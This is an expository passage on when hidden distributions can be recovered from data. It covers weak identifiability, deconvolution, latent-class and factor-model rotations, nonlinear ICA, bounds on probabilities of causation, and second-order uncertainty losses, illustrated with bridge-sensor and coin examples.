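In an appendix, Manenti and colleagues apply the method to pollution measurements from Beijing and map the links it found between monitoring stations. They call the result sensible but do not score it. The data set includes a graph based on the distances between stations, but this graph may not be the true one.

More pollution measurements would not solve this problem. They can show that a model has the wrong distribution of outcomes, which means that its f or its hidden distribution is wrong. But if the model's distribution of outcomes matches the measurements, its hidden distribution is guaranteed to be right only if the theorem's other assumptions hold, and the measurements alone cannot establish them.

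Researchers who estimate graphs in other ways face the same obstacle. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) presents a method for finding gene networks in breast cancer data. The method gives each possible link a probability of being real. Nobody knows the true graph for the cancer data, so the developers used 12 simulated graphs of 25 nodes to check whether these probabilities matched how often links were real. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Of the 7,046 possible links with probabilities below 20 percent, about 2 percent were real, although their average probability was close to zero. Links with intermediate probabilities were false more often than those probabilities implied. The developers recommend caution with such links and, ideally, a simulation matched to the analysis, though a simulation checks the method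 only under the simulation's own assumptions.

### When very different hidden distributions look almost the same

A hidden distribution can be identifiable in principle but almost impossible to estimate. Statisticians call this weak identifiability. Suppose a sensor gives the wrong state of the bridge 49 percent of the time. If the bridge is open with probability p, the sensor reports "open" with probability

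0.51p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.49 + 0.02p

Each p gives a different probability of an "open" report, so a forecaster with unlimited reports could recover p exactly. But hidden probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 produce "open" reports with probabilities of 0.504 and 0.508. Over n mornings, the observed share of "open" reports has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. The difference of 0.004 equals two standard errors when n is 62,500, which is about 170 years of daily reports. With a perfect sensor, 21 mornings would be enough.

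The loss therefore barely changes with the model's probability for the hidden variable. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected Brier score on the sensor's reports is 0.249984 when the model's probability is correct and 0.25 when it is 0.9. Training would probably stop long before the difference became detectable.

Weak identifiability also magnifies errors in f. To estimate p, the forecaster subtracts 0.49 from the share of "open" reports and divides by 0.02, which multiplies any error in the share by 50. Suppose the sensor is wrong 48 percent of the time rather than 49. With a true p of 0.7, the share is 0.48 + 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.508, and the forecaster concludes that p is 0.9. More reports would make the forecaster more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

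### Slow recovery of a continuous hidden variable

The same difficulty arises when the hidden variable is continuous. Suppose that traffic makes the true journey time X vary continuously, and that the log records Y = X + ε, where ε is an independent error with a known distribution. Recovering the distribution of X from that of Y is called deconvolution. The standard tool is the characteristic function, φ(t) = E[e^(itX)], which splits a distribution into waves, with larger t for shorter wavelengths. Adding independent noise multiplies characteristic functions:

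φ_Y(t) = φ_X(t) φ_ε(t)

If φ_ε is never zero, dividing φ_Y by it recovers φ_X, and with it the whole distribution of X. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, φ_ε(t) = e^(−σ²t²/2), which is never zero but shrinks very quickly as t grows. A ripple in the density of X with a wavelength of 4σ keeps 29 percent of its height in the density of Y. A ripple with a wavelength of 2σ keeps 0.7 percent, and one with a wavelength of σ keeps about three billionths.

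Random variation in n observations hides any wave whose remaining height is below about 1/√n. The shortest wavelength that a forecaster can detect is therefore roughly

2πσ/√(log n)

If the recording error has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, this is about 12 minutes with 1,000 journeys, 8.5 with a million and 6 with a trillion.

Fan (1991), in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problems*, proved that smoother noise makes the hidden density harder to recover. An earlier technical report, Fan (1988), gives the rates. For hidden densities with a bounded second derivative, the best achievable worst-case error at a point shrinks like 1/log n under normal noise, where n is the number of observations. Increasing n from 1,000 to a million therefore only halves the error. Under double-exponential noise, whose density has a sharp peak, the rate is n^(−2/9), and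 the same increase reduces the error by a factor of 4.6. With no noise, it reduces the error by a factor of about 16.

The logarithmic rates are worst cases. Butucea and Tsybakov (2004), in *Sharp optimality for density deconvolution with dominating bias*, show that the error falls faster than any power of log n when the hidden density is much smoother, such as the logistic. They note that statisticians often treat the logarithmic rates as a general pessimistic message about normal noise. Knowing the possible hidden states helps even more. If the true journey time can only be 30 or 50 minutes, a recording error of 5 minutes rarely makes one look like the other, and the error in the estimated probability of an open bridge shrinks like 1/√n.

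Changing the training loss does not remove the slow rates. Vashistha, Sarkar and Farahi (2026), in *Nonparametric Deconvolution and Denoising using Simulation Based Inference*, draw hidden values from a model, add simulated noise, and compare the results with the data by maximum mean discrepancy. If the model can represent the truth, the discrepancy from the true distribution shrinks like 1/√n. They also use an earlier result that the discrepancy between two noisy distributions exactly equals the discrepancy between the two hidden ones under a kernel smoothed by the noise. The smoothed kernel gives almost no weight to fine detail. Measured by the ordinary squared difference between densities, their guaranteed rate under normal noise is again only logarithmic. The loss can therefore be close to its minimum while the estimated hidden density is still far from the truth.

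### More observations of each case

Many independent reports of the same hidden state can help where a longer record does not. Suppose 10,000 sensors report every morning on whether the bridge is open, each wrong 49 percent of the time and independently of the others. The share of "open" reports is around 51 percent when the bridge is open and 49 percent when it is shut, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. A forecaster who calls the bridge open when more than half the reports are "open", and shut otherwise, is right on about 98 percent of mornings.

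*Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) proves a related result for a case where the forecaster must also learn f. In the paper's model, each person has hidden traits, such as abilities, and answers p yes/no questions. The chance of a "yes" depends on the traits and on unknown parameters of each question, such as its difficulty. If the distribution of traits can take any form, then for almost every set of question parameters, a change in the distribution of traits can exactly offset a small enough change in those parameters. The distribution of answers stays the same, so testing more people cannot reveal the change. Fixing the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments of the traits does not help either.

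Asking more questions helps. Cui and Xu show that, under regularity conditions, two sets of parameters that give the same distribution of answers to p questions can differ by at most C·exp(−c(log p)²), where C and c are positive constants. This bound eventually shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. As the numbers of people and questions both grow, estimates of the parameters and the trait distribution can therefore converge to the truth, even though neither is exactly identifiable for any fixed set of questions.

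## When can no amount of data determine the hidden distribution?

With enough data, a forecaster can learn how often the bridge is open even from a nearly useless sensor. But no amount of data on journey times alone can determine how closures divide between ships and repairs, because every split with the right total produces the same pattern of journey times.

### What identifiability means

Let θ stand for everything unknown in a model (the hidden probabilities and any unknown parameters of f), and let P_θ be the distribution of observations that θ produces. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if, for any two settings θ₁ and θ₂,

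P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that a model's parameters are identifiable if someone who knew the distribution of the observations exactly could work back to them. They stress that identifiability is a property of the model and not of any method for estimating it. It also doesn't depend on sample size.

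Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of a simulated coin. A program draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 both give 69 percent heads, so no number of tosses can distinguish them.

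However, the tosses do determine the ratio μ/σ. A quantity h(θ) is identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies h(θ₁) = h(θ₂), even when θ as a whole is not. The lack of identifiability is therefore harmless for a given question if all the values of θ that fit equally well imply the same answer.

### Two bridges on one route

Imagine that the driver's route crosses two bridges, which shut independently of each other with probabilities a and b. A journey is slow if either bridge is shut, and the log records only whether each journey was slow. A fast journey requires both to be open, so

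P(slow) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If 30 percent of journeys are slow, then (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.7, which is one equation with two unknowns. Any a from 0 to 0.3 solves it, with b = 1 − 0.7/(1 − a). Every closure of the first bridge causes a slow journey, so after a slow journey the chance that the first bridge was shut is a/0.3.

| First bridge shut | Second bridge shut | Slow journeys | Chance that the first was shut, after a slow journey | Slow journeys if the first never shut |
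|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.163 | 0.163 | 30% | 54% | 16% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

All three models have the same expected score on the log under any scoring rule. But a city that overhauled the first bridge would end slow journeys if the top row were true, and would not reduce them if the bottom row were true.

A trained model's values for a and b depend on where training started. If training adjusts a and b directly, in small steps down the slope of the loss, a model that starts at (0.4, 0.2) ends near (0.24, 0.08), and one that starts at (0.2, 0.4) ends near (0.08, 0.24). Both reach the lowest possible loss. A Bayesian would instead spread belief along the whole curve of lowest-loss values, in proportions set by the prior.

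Journeys over the first bridge alone settle the matter. If 10 percent of them are slow, then a = 0.1 and b = 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 0.22. After a slow journey over both bridges, the chance that the first was shut is 33 percent, and the chance that the second was shut is 74 percent. (The two add up to more than 100 percent because both are sometimes shut at once.)

This reasoning assumes that the first bridge shuts as often on the mornings of those extra journeys as on other mornings. The value of b also depends on the bridges shutting independently. Without that assumption, the second bridge could be shut on 20 to 30 percent of mornings, depending on how often the two shut together. Journeys over the second bridge alone would remove this uncertainty.

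### Labels and rotations

A model with the labels "open" and "shut" swapped fits the log just as well, and with r hidden states there are r! possible labelings. Allman and colleagues consider recovery up to a relabeling good enough for most practical purposes, since one outside fact, such as that the route over the bridge is faster, is enough to restore the names. Averaging several training runs without checking that their labels match can still give a wrong result. If one run gives "state 1" a probability of 0.7 and another, with the labels swapped, gives it 0.3, the average is 0.5, which is not the probability of either state.

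Rotations are harder to dismiss. Factor analysis explains observed variables, such as test scores, as weighted sums of a few hidden factors, such as abilities. In the classical version the factors are independent normal variables with variance 1. Take two tests whose scores x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. One model is

x₁ = s₁, x₂ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂

and another is

x₁ = 0.6t₁ + 0.8t₂, x₂ = t₁

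Suppose two models explain scores on the same two tests, one using hidden abilities s₁ and s₂ and the other using t₁ and t₂, where t₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ and t₂ = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂. If s₁ and s₂ are independent normal variables with variance 1, then so are t₁ and t₂. The two models then give the same distribution of scores, even though the first test measures a single ability in one model and a mix of two in the other. Data from more test-takers cannot show which model is right. A normal distribution is determined by its means and covariances, and two tests provide only two variances and one covariance, which are too few to determine the four coefficients relating scores to abilities.

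Either model can predict one score from the other, but a school that wants to train the ability behind the first test needs to know which model is right. Analysts usually choose among rotations by convention. Cui and Xu mention varimax, a method that looks for a simple pattern of coefficients. Such a rule ensures that everyone reports the same factors, but it isn't evidence that those factors are the true causes.

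The problem disappears if the hidden factors are independent and not normal. Two independent variables, each spread evenly over an interval of the same length, fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a large value of one coordinate restricts the other to a narrow range, so the coordinates are not independent. Two independent normal variables with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same however it is turned. Independent component analysis, or ICA, uses this difference to recover the factors, except for their order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying theorem to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

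### Any smooth function

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the observations are weighted sums of the factors. If the observations can instead be any smooth invertible function f of the factors, independence is no longer enough to identify the true factors, whatever their distributions. Darmois published a construction in 1952 that shows this, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized it slightly in 1999.

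Suppose x₁ is the driver's morning journey time and x₂ is the evening journey time, both varying continuously. The two are related, since bad weather slows both. For each day, define z as the share of days with the same morning time that had a shorter evening journey. Among days with any given morning time, z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and z determine x₂, so they qualify as two independent "hidden causes" of the data. Starting from the evening time gives a different pair, and starting from smooth mixtures of the two times gives infinitely many more. Any observed variable could therefore count as an independent component, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

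The problem affects a popular kind of neural network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to turn random hidden numbers into data such as images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) examined the hope that each hidden number would represent one feature of the image, such as an object's position. They prove that if a model has two or more independent continuous hidden variables, infinitely many transformations mix all of them but leave their joint distribution unchanged. One such transformation converts each variable to a normally distributed one, rotates the result and converts back. A second model whose hidden variables are the mixed ones can undo the mixing as the first step of its f, and so generate exactly the same images.

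The two models have the same distribution over the hidden variables and the same distribution over the data, but they infer different hidden values from a particular image. A model with the wrong f can therefore have latent calibration and still infer the wrong hidden values in every case.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets for which the true features were known. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without access to the true features. They leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, because real data may have a structure that a suitable model could exploit, but the designer has to supply the preference for that structure.

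### Hidden inputs that absorb part of the function

Another failure appears when training estimates a separate hidden value for every recorded case. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) studies models of the form y = f(x, z; W) + noise, where W is the network's weights. For instance, y could be a patient's response to a treatment, x their blood pressure and z their unrecorded stress level. The model assumes that z comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and does not depend on x.

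In their simplest case f is W(x + z), apart from a gentler slope for negative values. For any positive number C,

W(x + z) = (W/C)(x + z′), where z′ = (C − 1)x + Cz

so a change in the weight can be exactly offset by a change in the hidden values. Let W = 2, x = 3 and z = 0.5, which gives an output of 7. With C = 0.9 the weight becomes 2.22 and the hidden value 0.15, and the output is again 7. For a new patient with x = 3, nobody knows z, and the model averages over it. The true average is about 6, while the altered model predicts about 6.7.

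More data makes this worse. The model considers hidden values near zero more probable, so it favors whichever explanation makes them smaller. If m is the mean square of x and s the mean square of z, then the mean square of z′ is

(1 − C)²m + C²s

For m larger than s, this is below s whenever C lies between (m − s)/(m + s) and 1. With m = 9 and s = 1, C must lie between 0.8 and 1. Each new case adds another hidden value that counts in favor of the wrong weight, while the prior on W counts only once. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, as the number of cases grows, the probability approaches 1 that some wrong combination of weight and hidden values beats the true one.

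The problem comes from choosing the weight and all the hidden values together. Averaging over z before choosing W gives different distributions of y for W = 2 and W = 2.22, so the data do determine the weight in the one-node case, and this is not quite a failure of identifiability in the sense defined above. Yacoby and colleagues report that approximating the average is also difficult in larger networks. Their method adds terms to the training loss that keep the hidden values independent of x and close to their assumed distribution, which improved both predictions and uncertainty estimates in their tests.

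### Outcomes that nobody can observe together

In a large randomized trial, 60 percent of patients recover with a treatment and 40 percent recover without it. These rates do not determine what share of patients recover only because of the treatment, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

Let q be the share of patients who would recover either way. The share who recover only with treatment is then 0.6 − q, and the share who recover only without it is 0.4 − q. The probabilities of recovering with treatment and without it add up to 1, so the two events need not overlap, and q can be as low as 0. It cannot exceed the smaller probability, 0.4. These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds on the probability that two events both happen, which *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) applies to this problem. The share helped by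 treatment, 0.6 − q, therefore lies between 20 and 60 percent.

| Patient would recover | If q is 40% | If q is 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Either way | 40% | 0% |
| Only with treatment | 20% | 60% |
| Only without treatment | 0% | 40% |
| Neither way | 40% | 0% |

Every value in between is also possible, and a larger trial would not narrow the range. The trial determines only the difference between the share helped and the share harmed, which is 20 percentage points in both columns. That difference is enough for a health service to choose between treating everyone and treating no one, but a doctor cannot use it to work out whether the treatment harms nobody or two patients in five.

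Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If p₁ and p₀ are the recovery rates with and without treatment, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Such bounds also apply to lawsuits. Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to a substance more than doubled the risk of a disease. If no other factor distorts the comparison, a doubled risk means that at least half of the exposed people who fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. The true share can be much higher, so exposure may still be the probable cause of an illness when it less than doubles the risk.

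If we assume the treatment never prevents a recovery, the share harmed is zero and the share helped is exactly 20 percent. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and the trial alone cannot confirm it.

Records of what patients choose for themselves can narrow the range. Suppose that outside the trial half of all patients choose treatment, and that 90 percent of them recover, compared with 50 percent of those who decline. Together with the trial's overall rates, these figures imply that only 30 percent of those who choose treatment would have recovered without it, and only 30 percent of those who decline would have recovered with it. Applying the formula to each group shows that treatment would help 60 to 70 percent of the first group and 0 to 30 percent of the second, or 30 to 50 percent of all patients. Treatment would therefore harm at least 10 percent of patients, which rules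 out monotonicity. The calculation requires the trial and the records to describe the same population.

Other characteristics recorded before treatment can narrow the bounds in the same way (*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, 2026). *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) extends the theory to treatments and outcomes with more than two values. It proves that a single formula gives the tightest bounds that experimental and observational data together allow.

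### Measuring the same state several times

Some of these failures can be remedied with different data or a further assumption. One remedy is to measure the same hidden state several times. Two sensors on the bridge, each wrong 20 percent of the time, are not enough if the forecaster doesn't know their error rates. If the bridge is open with probability 0.7, each sensor reports "open" on 62 percent of mornings. Each would report "open" equally often if the bridge were open half the time and the sensors reported "open" on 89.5 percent of open mornings and 34.5 percent of shut ones. The share of mornings on which both sensors report "open" is also the same in both cases.

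A third sensor of the same kind separates the two explanations. All three report "shut" on 15.9 percent of mornings if the first explanation is right and on 14.1 percent if the second is. In general, let dᵢ be the difference between sensor i's chance of reporting "open" when the bridge is open and when it is shut, and let p be the probability that it is open. If the sensors err independently, the covariance of any two reports is

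cᵢⱼ = p(1 − p)dᵢdⱼ

and the average product of all three reports' deviations from their means is

t = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d₁d₂d₃

The forecaster can compute all of these from the reports. The unknown accuracies cancel in the ratio

t²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2p)²/(p(1 − p))

which equals 0.762 for p = 0.7 and for p = 0.3, but for no other value. Only the choice of labels remains open.

Allman and colleagues derive a general result from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. With r hidden states and yes/no measurements that are independent once the state is given, the parameters are identifiable up to relabeling if the number of measurements is at least

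2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives three measurements for two states and five for three or four. The guarantee is "generic", meaning that it can fail for exceptional parameter values that together have zero volume, such as a sensor whose reports ignore the bridge. Counting parameters is not a substitute for the theorem. Three states and four yes/no measurements have 14 parameters and 15 independent observed frequencies, yet infinitely many parameter settings fit the same frequencies.

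Repeated readings of one sensor can replace several sensors if the bridge's state tends to persist. With two states and a yes/no sensor, reports from three consecutive mornings are enough to determine the hidden distribution for almost all parameter values. This doesn't work if each morning is independent of the last, as in the driver's log, because yesterday's report carries no information about today's state.

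This remedy assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If fog causes errors in all three sensors at once, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. The remedy also requires knowing the number of hidden states in advance.

### Conditions that change the hidden variables

A recorded variable that changes the hidden distribution can also help. In the normal case, rotation goes undetected because the cloud of hidden values is round. If the variance of one factor rises from 1 to 4 at night, the nighttime cloud is an ellipse. Factors rotated by 45 degrees are then independent during the day but have a covariance of 1.5 at night, so requiring independence under both conditions rules out that rotation.

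Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) prove a version of this for nonlinear f in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. The hidden components must be independent given the recorded variable, and f must be one-to-one. If there are n components and each one's distribution has k parameters that can change with the recorded variable, that variable needs nk + 1 values at which the parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. For five components with changing means and variances, that is 11 values. The data then determine the components up to a linear transformation and a separate rescaling of each. Under further conditions, the data determine them up to reordering and rescaling alone.

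The proof sketched by Hyvärinen and colleagues depends on f being the same under every condition. The log density of an observation is a sum of terms for the hidden components plus a term for how f stretches or compresses space. Subtracting one condition's log density from another's removes the stretching term and leaves linear equations that connect the components of any two models that fit.

In simulations with five hidden components and 40 conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues' estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true components, while three kinds of VAE that did not use the conditions failed to recover the components. If the components are normal and only their means change, the theorem does not rule out some rotations. The published paper extended the result to discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the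 claim.

In the two-bridge example, a tide table alone would not be enough to determine how often each bridge closes. If the tide affects only the first bridge, the log gives two values, the share of slow journeys at high water and the share at low water, but there are three unknowns: the first bridge's closure probability at each tide and the second bridge's closure probability. Knowing that the first bridge never closes at low water would be enough, because the second bridge would then cause every slow journey at low water.

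### Interventions and restrictions on f

Keeping the first bridge open for a month would also reveal how often the second causes delays. Interventions are especially useful for finding which variable causes the other. If x₁ and x₂ are normal variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, then a model in which x₁ causes x₂ and one in which x₂ causes x₁ fit the data equally well. Raising x₁ by one unit would raise x₂ by 0.6 on average under the first model and not at all under the second. Such experiments can be expensive or unethical, and they must not disturb anything else that affects the outcome. They also do not remove the treatment bounds, because even a perfect trial gives each patient only one of the two treatments.

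Restricting f is the easiest remedy because it needs no new data. If the forecaster knows f, and f is one-to-one at some input, the theorem of Manenti and colleagues applies. Linear functions with non-normal factors are identifiable, and Hyvärinen and colleagues review weaker restrictions, such as requiring f to be made of linear pieces or each factor to affect only a few observations. But a restriction can exclude too much. For example, if f must preserve distances and angles around every point, it can't be nonlinear. The answer is only as reliable as the restriction, which the data can't justify if a model without it fits equally well.

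### Similar predictions, different representations

Identifiability theorems assume that two models have exactly the same distribution of observations. Trained models never match exactly, so it matters whether nearly equal distributions imply nearly equal hidden structure. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies this for the internal representations of neural networks, which are the lists of numbers a network computes from an input before making its prediction. These representations are hidden inside a model rather than in the world, but the mathematical problem is similar.

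In the models they consider, which include many language models and image classifiers, the probability of a label y for an input x is proportional to

exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the representation of the input and g(y) is a list of numbers for the label. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and their representations use all the available dimensions, then one model's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

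Nielsen and colleagues prove that this conclusion can fail completely when the probabilities are only nearly equal. One network might arrange its inputs in clusters around a circle, one cluster for each label, while a second network arranges the same clusters in a different order. As the label vectors g(y) grow longer, both networks assign almost all probability to the same label for every input, so the KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero, but the arrangements stay as different as before. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never exceeded 0.001.

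They saw a comparable rearrangement in two image classifiers that differed only in their training run. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their representations had a linear similarity of only 0.55. Models can therefore perform almost equally well without learning similar representations. The result is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal distributions, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. In other experiments on simulated data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

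KL divergence misses these differences because it gives little weight to improbable labels. Lowering a label's probability from one in a million to one in a billion adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence but changes the logarithm of the probability by 6.9. A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compares models by their logits, the scores f(x) · g(y) before conversion to probabilities. A small enough average difference in logits does guarantee similar representations. KL divergence gives a guarantee only if every label has at least some minimum probability τ, in which case

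(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL

With 50,000 possible labels, τ is at most 1/50,000, and the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of more than 20,000.

This matters for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by minimizing KL divergence. In tests on image data, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved more of its internal structure than students trained to minimize KL divergence. A linear classifier could recover features of the image from the teacher's representations, but was much less successful with those of the KL-trained students.

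## Can a model learn how uncertain it should be about an unobserved probability?

A hidden variable can itself be a probability. For example, suppose every coin in a fair bag lands heads half the time, while in a trick bag half of the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails. If a forecaster draws many coins from one bag and tosses each one once, about half land heads whichever bag it is, so no number of coins can show which bag they came from. Tossing each coin twice is enough to tell, because the two results agree half the time for coins from the fair bag and every time for coins from the trick bag.

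A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over probabilities. For the fair bag it puts all its weight on 0.5, and for the trick bag it puts half on 0 and half on 1. Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty about the probability itself "epistemic" and the uncertainty that would remain if the probability were known "aleatoric". Before a toss, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for the fair bag and entirely epistemic for the trick bag.

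*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model looks at an X-ray and gives a 50 percent chance that the patient needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous to everyone, or it may be clear to a specialist but not to the model. A better model would help only in the second case.

The bridge example is a milder case. Without the tide table, a forecaster doesn't know the day's probability, which is 0.5 on half of all mornings and 0.9 on the other half. This second-order distribution has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04.

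### Why one outcome per case is not enough

Several methods train a network to output a second-order distribution Q for each case, using a loss L(Q, y) that compares Q with a single outcome y. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any such loss can reward the true Q in the way that a strictly proper scoring rule rewards the true predictive distribution. In their definition of the expected loss, nature draws a probability p from the true second-order distribution Q*, then draws y with that probability. For a yes/no outcome, this gives

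S(Q, Q*) = E[p L(Q, 1) + (1 − p) L(Q, 0)] = m L(Q, 1) + (1 − m) L(Q, 0)

where m is the mean of p under Q*. Nothing else about Q* enters the formula. The fair bag and the trick bag both have a mean of 0.5, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. A strictly proper loss would have to rank the report "fair bag" ahead of "trick bag" when the coins are fair and behind it when they are not, which is impossible.

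A loss can still be proper in the weaker sense, and the squared error of Q's mean is an example. Bengs and colleagues used a different approach, analyzing broad classes of loss functions for both labels and numerical outcomes, and concluded that there seems to be no strictly proper second-order loss.

### False certainty and imported priors

Some popular losses even reward the wrong spread. One common choice averages an ordinary loss over the probabilities in Q. The Q that minimizes this average puts all its weight on one value, much as averaged point losses push a hidden distribution toward a single state. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove that this happens for every convex loss, including the log score, at any sample size. After three heads in three tosses, Q puts all its weight on a heads probability of 1. Q shows no more uncertainty after 7 heads in 10 tosses than after 7,000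 heads in 10,000, because it puts all its weight on 0.7 in both cases.

To prevent this, developers add a penalty, λ times the KL divergence of Q from a fixed distribution Q₀, which is usually uniform. The penalty has a respectable origin. With the log score, a single observation and λ = 1, the Q with the lowest penalized loss is exactly the one that Bayes' rule gives for the prior Q₀. But training averages the loss over all examples and applies the penalty to each of them. For one coin with a share h of heads and a uniform Q₀, the best Q is then proportional to

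p^(h/λ) (1 − p)^((1−h)/λ)

The number of tosses does not appear. This Q is the belief of a Bayesian who started from a uniform prior and saw 1/λ tosses, however many there really were. If 70 percent of the tosses land heads, the results are:

| Penalty weight λ | Equivalent number of tosses | Mean of Q | Standard deviation of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
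| 0.01 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The choice of λ therefore determines how uncertain the model will be. In a simulation with ten tosses of a fair coin and squared-error loss, Bengs and colleagues found that the best Q was a single point when λ was 0.00001 and almost uniform when λ was 1. Reducing λ as the data grow would help. For a single coin, setting it to one over the number of tosses gives the ordinary Bayesian answer. But they object that the learner's uncertainty would still be set from outside the learner, and conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian and needs a prior. Bayesians are unlikely to consider that a defect, but it does mean that minimizing a loss cannot replace choosing a prior.

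### One coin or a bag of coins

Estimating Q in the usual way requires a sample of probabilities. Bengs and colleagues argue that no such sample can exist even in principle, because the true probability for a given case is constant. This is right for a single coin, whose probability of heads is one fixed number. Q describes someone's opinion about that number. Two people with different priors can hold different opinions after seeing the same tosses, and there is no true Q to prove either of them wrong.

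A bag of coins does have a true Q, because the coins differ. It could be estimated by tossing each coin thousands of times and plotting the results. The positive results below concern populations of this kind. They apply to trained models because a model gives the same output for many different cases. For example, all the X-rays that receive a forecast of 50 percent form such a population, and a claim about how their true probabilities vary can be right or wrong.

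This covers only part of what a forecaster may not know. Suppose someone draws ten coins from an unlabeled bag, tosses each one twice, and gets the same result on both tosses of every coin. The fair bag would produce this only once in 1,024 attempts, so the trick bag looks likely. But how likely depends on how probable each bag was beforehand, which is again a matter of opinion unless someone chose the bag from a known population of bags.

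In *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a 2024 post on a statistics blog, Jessica points out that a point estimate is enough whenever the goal is a low expected loss, but sees value in the spread of Q for communicating beliefs and finding faults in a model. The mean is enough for a bet on one toss, but a bet that the same coin will land heads twice wins 25 percent of the time with the fair bag and 50 percent with the trick bag. A trial toss reveals everything about a coin from the trick bag and nothing about one from the fair bag, so its value also depends on the spread.

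### What several outcomes per case determine

The probability that k tosses of a randomly drawn coin all land heads is the average of pᵏ, the k-th moment of Q. The probability of any other result of k tosses is also the average of a degree-k polynomial in p, so it depends only on the first k moments. With enough coins, k tosses of each therefore determine the first k moments of Q and nothing else.

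The probabilities of the outcomes of two tosses give the mean and variance of the hidden probability. Suppose the driver crosses the bridge twice each morning at the same state of the tide, with enough time between trips that whether the bridge is open on one trip is independent of whether it is open on the other. The probability that both trips are fast is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.53. If the probability of a fast trip were always 0.7, this would be 0.49. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the hidden probability.

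Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) note in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that two tosses of each coin can occasionally determine the distribution of the coins' probabilities. If all four results (two heads, two tails, and one of each in either order) are equally common, the variance is zero and almost every coin must be fair. Usually more than one distribution fits. For example, suppose half of the coins in a bag land heads with probability 0.25 and half with probability 0.75. A second bag would give the same expected results if three quarters of its coins were fair, one eighth always landed heads and one eighth always landed tails.

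| Number of tosses | All heads, coins of 0.25 and 0.75 | All heads, mostly fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.172 |

Three tosses per coin cannot separate the bags, although only one of them contains coins that never land heads.

Tian and colleagues measure the error in an estimated Q by the average distance that probability must move to turn the estimate into the true Q. With t tosses per coin, every method has an expected error above 1/(4t) for some bag, no matter how many coins there are. Matching the first t moments keeps the error below about π/t when the number of coins is large enough. Plotting each coin's share of heads is simpler but less accurate, because the error shrinks only like 1/√t. If every coin is fair and is tossed twice, about a quarter of them land heads both times and so appear always to land heads.

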